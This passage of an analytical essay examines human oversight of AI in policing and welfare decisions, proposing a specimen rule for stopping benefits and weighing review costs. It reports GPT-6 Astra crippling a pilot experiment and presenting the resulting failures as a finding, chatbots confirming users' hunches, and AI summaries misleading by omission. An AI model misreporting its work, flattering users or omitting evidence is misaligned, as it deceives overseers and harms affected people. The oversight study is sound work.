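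| Puzzle solvers tested by Shaw and Nave | A chatbot with planted errors | They accepted about 73% of wrong answers |
| 46 physicians tested by Chanda and colleagues | Llama-4 Scout, making its own mistakes | They gave up a right answer in 17 of 48 cases |
| 1,053 testers hired by Anthropic | Claude Code in 2026, with planted dangerous commands | They approved 86% of the commands |

Only the Claude Code figures come from a recent system. GPT-4, ChatGPT-4o and Llama-4 Scout are all well behind the best models of late 2026. This matters most when comparing doctors with AI, because newer models would probably widen the AI's lead. On a larger set of dermatology questions that Chanda and colleagues used, GPT-5, itself no longer new, got 93.0% right.

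The results from studies with planted errors should stay relevant longer, because they depend mainly on how people react to a wrong answer. But current models probably make errors much less often than these studies planted them, so people may check current models even less, as with accurate live face alerts. The remaining errors may also be harder to spot.

### Does AI let police avoid responsibility?

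Vagle's account of Angela Lipps's 163 days in jail appeared in the Stanford Law Review Online in September 2026. He argues that AI makes police less accountable. In his view, officers don't know how the software reaches its answer, and because it presents one "best" answer, they have less reason to look for others. He relates this to agnotology, the study of how people and institutions deliberately produce ignorance.

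Vagle draws on automation bias and on Shaw and Nave's work to argue that officers will tend to accept an AI's answer. Fluent language makes this worse, because people take it as a sign of understanding. Chatbots also tend to agree with their users, so an officer who asks about a hunch may have it confirmed. When an arrest turns out to be wrong, the department can blame the software, which can't be held responsible. He calls this an "accountability sink". In the Lipps case, the maker of the face search software said that police must corroborate its results independently, while West Fargo police pointed to a partner agency's use of AI.

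The weakest part of this argument is its emphasis on the software's inner workings. A detective doesn't need to understand a neural network to find out where Lipps was on the day of the fraud. Vagle himself writes that an investigation before the arrest would easily have shown that she was in Tennessee. That is an argument for requiring independent evidence, and it would apply equally to an anonymous tip, whose origins are just as obscure. He also attributes the arrest entirely to the software's error, while acknowledging that it is unclear how much corroboration police did.

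People don't always defer to AI. Physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study rejected most of the wrong advice when they had initially been right, and AI made them more accurate overall. Software can also keep better records than people do. Anthropic can count how often its users refuse a command, but nobody knows how often detectives drop a weak lead. Vagle accepts that automation may increase accountability in some uses, as some police organisations claim, but expects the problems to outweigh most of the benefits.

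His pessimism is more convincing about current police work. The physicians knew their subject and had to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's answer and judging each of its sources. An officer using Draft One sees the software's version before writing her own, and the software keeps no record of what she changed.

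## What would a lead-only rule for advanced AI need?

Suppose a welfare agency has an advanced AI system read every claimant's file and make recommendations, including whose benefit to stop. The agency borrows the police rule, so officials may use a recommendation to decide whom to investigate but may not stop a payment on that basis alone. This protects claimants only if five conditions are met. The rule must restrict a definite action. There must be evidence that the AI didn't produce. Officials must be able to judge that evidence and have time to do so. Breaches must leave a record that someone else can find.

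A benefits agency could meet all five conditions with some effort. Many other uses of advanced AI would fail at least one.

### An action to hold back

Making an arrest and stopping a payment are both easy to recognise as actions. Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, argue that narrow tools such as face matching made this sort of boundary easy to set. The software returns one kind of result, so an agency can specify where the software's role ends and a person's responsibility begins. General-purpose AI, meaning software built on large language models, will attempt any task that someone can describe. The model that drafts an official's emails can also summarise a witness statement or sort child-protection referrals by urgency.

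A lead-only rule restricts how people act on an AI's output, so it doesn't cover cases they never reach because the AI ranked them low. If the AI puts a child's case at the bottom of a pile of 300 and the social worker never reaches it, she has taken no action for the rule to restrict. The agency could sensibly have someone read a random sample from the bottom of the pile, but this would need a separate rule.

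Even a definite action has to wait for the check. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic risks, argues that reviewers have little control unless they have the information, time and power to step in while they can still change what happens. The welfare agency's payment system should therefore prevent a benefit from being stopped until an official has approved the decision. A check made a week after the AI stops the payment would come too late.

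### Evidence the AI did not produce

An advanced AI system can supply both a recommendation and its apparent support, whereas a face search can't produce supporting evidence such as phone records. For example, an AI might recommend stopping a woman's disability benefit on the grounds that she has gone back to work, summarise her bank statements, point to two deposits from a shop and draft the letter. Relins and Birks warn that such an output can mislead without containing any false statements, because the AI can leave out relevant evidence. Here it might leave out that the deposits ended in March, when she gave up the job.

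How many mistakes an official catches depends on where the supporting evidence comes from. In a hypothetical set of ten wrong recommendations, the AI's own summary might support nine, because whatever misled the AI about the file also shaped the summary. The employer's payroll records might support only one. An official who relied on the summary would then catch one mistake, compared with nine for an official who asked the employer.

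A second AI system helps only to the extent that its mistakes differ from the first one's. Another copy of the same model would probably misread the file in the same way. A different model might do better, but it would still rely on the same file, just as a second examiner compares the same two faces.

Evidence can count even if the AI found it. A payslip is equally good evidence of a claimant's job whether a person or an AI found it. But the official needs to see the payslip itself and be able to look for evidence the AI left out. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends access to primary evidence for this reason, as one of several tests of whether a reviewer has real power.

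Some AI advice can't be confirmed with outside evidence. If the AI recommends taking a child into care because it predicts neglect next year, a social worker can check the facts behind the prediction, but no one can yet confirm the prediction itself. This may be the most serious limit of lead-only rules, since people will want advanced AI for predictions and difficult judgements at least as much as for finding facts.

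### When the AI judges better than its reviewer

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, points out that agencies adopt algorithms because the algorithms predict better than people do, yet ask the same people to check the predictions.

Suppose the AI is wrong in 1% of cases, an official working alone would be wrong in 10%, and their mistakes are unrelated. In 1,000 cases they would disagree 108 times, and the AI would be right in 99 of those. If the official always followed her own view, she would correct nine of the AI's mistakes but add 99 of her own.

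How the best models compare with people depends heavily on the task. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI designs experiments for AI research. Models proposed experiments on eight problems and drew conclusions from the results, while the same separate coding agent ran the experiments each time. Twenty-four human experts also attempted the problems under the same conditions. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the best expert attempt on each problem (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its runs cost an average of $282 each, compared with $9,123 for the experts.

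A month later, a test by the research group Epoch AI suggested the opposite. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that six models were tried on tasks from the group's own work, and none met the standard the group expects of employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round in which the two best models averaged 65% of the available points. One of them, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models.

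The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose problems with a quick, clear score, so a model could soon find out whether an idea had worked. When they withheld the scoring method on four of the problems, the two models they tried became about half as efficient, although with so few problems this could be chance. The models were also worse than the experts at judging whether an improvement was meaningful. The strongest experts began by measuring how much results varied between runs, whereas Anthropic's Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

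A reviewer who is worse than the AI at the task overall can still catch some of its mistakes if she sees the raw material. Someone who read only GPT-6 Astra's conclusions would learn that the models often failed, but not that the experiment had cut them off, which was visible in the failed runs. The benefits official probably can't weigh up a long medical file better than the AI, but she can find out whether the claimant still works at the shop. A lead-only rule for advanced AI should therefore require her to find a new fact, not just give her opinion of the AI's reasoning.

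### How much checking can an agency afford?

Suppose the AI makes 1,000 recommendations a day, 1% of them are wrong, and each check takes 15 minutes. Checking them all takes 250 hours a day, which requires more than 31 full-time officials. If the officials catch half of the ten errors and wrongly reject 2% of the 990 good recommendations, they stop five errors and lose about 20 good recommendations.

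Whether that is worthwhile depends on the stakes. Let *H* be the harm done by an error that goes ahead, *G* the loss from rejecting a good recommendation, and *C* the cost of an hour's checking. Full review is worth having if:

$$5H > 20G + 250C$$

If a rejected recommendation costs the agency $1,000 and an hour of checking costs $40, the right-hand side is $30,000, and full review is worthwhile when each error would do more than $6,000 of harm. Wrongly sending someone a form to fill in does far less harm than that, but wrongly stopping the payment that covers a family's rent could easily do more, especially if they lose their home, since paying the arrears won't get it back.

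The agency could instead check only the gravest 2% of recommendations, the 20 a day that would stop a payment, and let officials act on the rest unchecked. That takes five hours. Officials would still wrongly reject four good recommendations for every error they stopped, but they would have more time for each case. If they spent two hours on each, enough to contact the employer and the claimant, they might catch 90% of the errors and wrongly reject only 0.5% of the sound recommendations. The table gives the totals over 100 working days, assuming that the gravest recommendations are also wrong 1% of the time.

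| What officials check | Hours | Errors stopped | Good recommendations lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, 15 minutes each | 25,000 | 500 | 1,980 |
| The gravest 2%, 15 minutes each | 500 | 10 | 40 |
| The gravest 2%, two hours each | 4,000 | 18 | 10 |

The arrangement in the last row takes less than a sixth of the time of full review. It also misses about 980 errors in the cases nobody checks, which is acceptable only if those errors are minor and the agency can reverse them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a similar arrangement, with individual approval only for cases above a certain value or involving vulnerable people, because approving every case turns into rubber-stamping as the volume grows.

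Another way to choose cases for review is by how confident the AI is. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) presents a method that sends decisions to an expert so that, over time, no more than a chosen share of errors escapes review. The guarantee holds however poor the AI's confidence scores are, but if the scores carry no information, reviewing 90% of the errors means reviewing about 90% of the cases. The method also assumes that the expert is always right. If officials review 90% of the errors but catch only half of those, 55% of all errors get through.

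The workload may not stay at 20 cases a day either. At two hours each, those cases need five officials. Say the agency has ten and hires five more every year. If the number of cases doubles every year, the work outgrows the staff in two years, and starting with 20 officials would delay that by only nine months. If the cases doubled every two years, the staff could keep up for six years. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) proves that extra reviewers only postpone the problem when their number grows steadily and the work compounds. Slowing the growth of the work is more effective. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes a maximum load for each reviewer. Once the queue exceeded it, the system would have to slow down, pause its less urgent work or wait for more reviewers.

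### Will a breach leave a trace?

Advanced AI could leave better records than a face search does. An agency that routes every recommendation through its own system can log what the AI proposed, which documents the official opened and how long she spent on them.

But officials can consult an AI without using the agency's system. Relins and Birks note that staff adopt these tools on their own about as much as agencies roll them out. If an official asks a chatbot on her phone whether a claimant sounds fit to work, then writes up the answer as her own opinion, she leaves no record of using AI, so the agency can't enforce a rule that applies only to AI recommendations. The agency could cover most of these cases by requiring outside evidence for every decision to stop a benefit, whether a person or an AI suggested it.

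A log of approvals doesn't show whether anyone checked the AI's output, either. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* warns that a recorded review may be poor evidence that the organisation could have stopped a mistake. The agency and anyone auditing it need to know what the official found.

### A specimen rule for stopping a benefit

A rule for this agency might read as follows.

1. This rule covers every decision to stop or suspend a benefit, or to cut it by more than a tenth, whether or not an AI system recommended it.
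2. Before making the decision, an official must obtain at least one original record or first-hand statement that bears on the reason for it and would probably be different if the claimant were still eligible. The official must get this from its source and not from the AI system. An AI's score, summary or reasons do not count, and neither does another AI's agreement or a claimant's failure to reply.
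3. The official must ask the claimant for an explanation and list any evidence that points the other way.
4. A second official, who has not seen the AI's recommendation, must decide the case from the evidence. The agency must keep paying until then.
5. The payment system must reject any order that lacks a complete record, including the recommendation, each piece of evidence with its source and date, and both officials' decisions. Officials must also record every recommendation they drop, and why.
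6. Every three months, an outside auditor must re-examine 200 of these decisions, chosen at random, and publish how many lacked the required evidence and how many were wrong. The auditor must also plant invented cases with known errors among the recommendations.
7. If the evidence was missing, the agency must restore the benefit with arrears. If more than 5% of the audited decisions lacked it, the agency may not use AI to select claimants until the auditor confirms that it has fixed the problem.

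The second provision matters most. Its test of whether a record "would probably be different" is a likelihood ratio in plain words. In the example of the woman and the shop, the payroll record counts because it would show that she left in March, while the AI's account of her deposits doesn't count. The third provision addresses cases like Nijeer Parks's, in which police had fingerprints and DNA that might have cleared him but didn't wait for the results.

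The fifth requires officials to attach the evidence itself, whereas Detroit's arrest form lets a detective tick a box instead. The seventh puts the main penalty on the agency, so officials have less reason than Detroit's police to hide a colleague's breach.

An audit of 200 decisions is big enough to be useful. If 2% of all decisions lacked the required evidence, the auditor would have a 98% chance of finding at least one of them.

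Planted errors matter because real ones are rare. If officials reviewed 20 cases a day and 1% were wrong, they would meet about one error in a working week. Adding one planted error a day would raise that to about six a week and show how many they miss. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends such tests partly because they keep reviewers engaged.

Audits take staff time, but doing too few can increase the total workload. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) simulated a fraud team that may automate decisions only after audits have shown that this is safe enough. On one dataset, when 5% of automated decisions were audited, people had to review 27.0% of all cases because the audits produced too little evidence to justify more automation. Auditing 10% reduced that share to 23.2%, while auditing 30% raised it to 37.6%. The best rate will differ between agencies.

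Under the rule, some ineligible people will keep their benefits because nobody can find outside evidence against them. A government could reasonably accept that for disability payments but not for large business subsidies.

### Should governments rely on human review at all?

Green surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stress human discretion, and seven require human input to be "meaningful". He argues that none of these approaches has good evidence behind it, since most research finds that people are bad at judging when to overrule an algorithm, even with training or explanations.

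His second objection is that a policy of human oversight makes a doubtful algorithm look safe to adopt, then shifts the blame for its mistakes onto frontline workers. This would hold even if people were better at oversight. After the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams, the companies behind Detroit's face search system and the city's police chief all blamed the investigators, although the companies and the chief's department had chosen to deploy it.

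The first objection is weaker against the specimen rule than against most of the policies Green surveyed. Much of his evidence concerns people deciding whether to trust a prediction, which an official with a payroll record doesn't have to do. He also criticises a Wisconsin court for allowing judges to consider a risk score in sentencing only if the score didn't determine the sentence. He says there is no reason to use a score that can't change any decision. A lead-only rule avoids this contradiction when there are facts to look for, because the AI's output changes where the official looks and the facts decide the case. The contradiction remains for predictions, where there may be nothing further to find.

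The second objection applies fully to the specimen rule. If anyone asked whether an agency should be using AI to pick out disabled people for investigation at all, the agency could point to the rule's seven careful provisions. *Humanwashing* (2026) makes a related criticism of the phrase "human in the loop". Where regulation exempts systems that involve a person in some way, organisations have an incentive to claim that a person is involved and to stay vague about what that person does.

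Those who want better-designed oversight accept much of this. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework that came out of a 2025 research seminar, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) concede that poor design can leave people responsible for preventing harm but without the power to prevent it. They propose judging oversight by whether it reduces harm, and spreading it over several layers. One person might correct a single output, another might watch for patterns over weeks, and a third might enforce the regulations. The specimen rule similarly divides oversight among two officials and an auditor.

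*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) cites four requirements for an effective overseer: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Roughly, she must be able to change the outcome, know enough to see when she should, be able to follow through, and want to do the job properly. An official with a monthly target for stopping payments could meet the first three requirements but not the fourth, and approve nearly every stop the AI recommends.

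European law is moving in this direction. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) contrasts the GDPR's restriction on "solely" automated decisions, which a person rubber-stamping the output can seem to satisfy, with the AI Act's stricter requirement of effective oversight. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), the Act expects overseers to watch for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, and be able to disregard or reverse the system's output.

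Green and the designers disagree mostly about the burden of proof. Gaube and colleagues treat human oversight as a critical and perhaps final safeguard, though they acknowledge that researchers don't yet understand when it works. Green would assume that it fails until an agency shows otherwise. Before adopting an algorithm, the agency would have to test it in a laboratory with people, including the practitioners who would use it, and publish a written justification for public review and approval. Green's assumption seems safer given the evidence from face matching, where departments adopted lead-only rules years before anyone measured what officers did with them.

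Others would restrict how AI is used in the first place. Green thinks some uses, including police facial recognition, should be off limits however good the oversight. Relins and Birks want police to pause operational use of general-purpose AI until there is adequate evidence about it, and to prefer the simplest tool that will do the job. They argue that nobody can calculate an error rate for open-ended text because there is no agreed standard for a correct answer.

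That argument is convincing for an intelligence summary, but less so for a recommendation to stop a benefit, because an auditor can often find out whether the claimant was eligible. Tying the AI's advice to one definite action makes its errors countable again. This supports using lead-only rules in a few well-chosen places, but does little to weaken the case for a pause elsewhere.

An agency could collect some of the missing evidence without putting anyone's benefit at risk. For six months, the AI would make recommendations that no official sees, officials would decide cases as they do now, and an auditor would compare the two. The comparison would give a fair estimate of how often the AI is wrong, but it couldn't show whether officials would keep phoning employers after seeing the AI be right several hundred times in a row.
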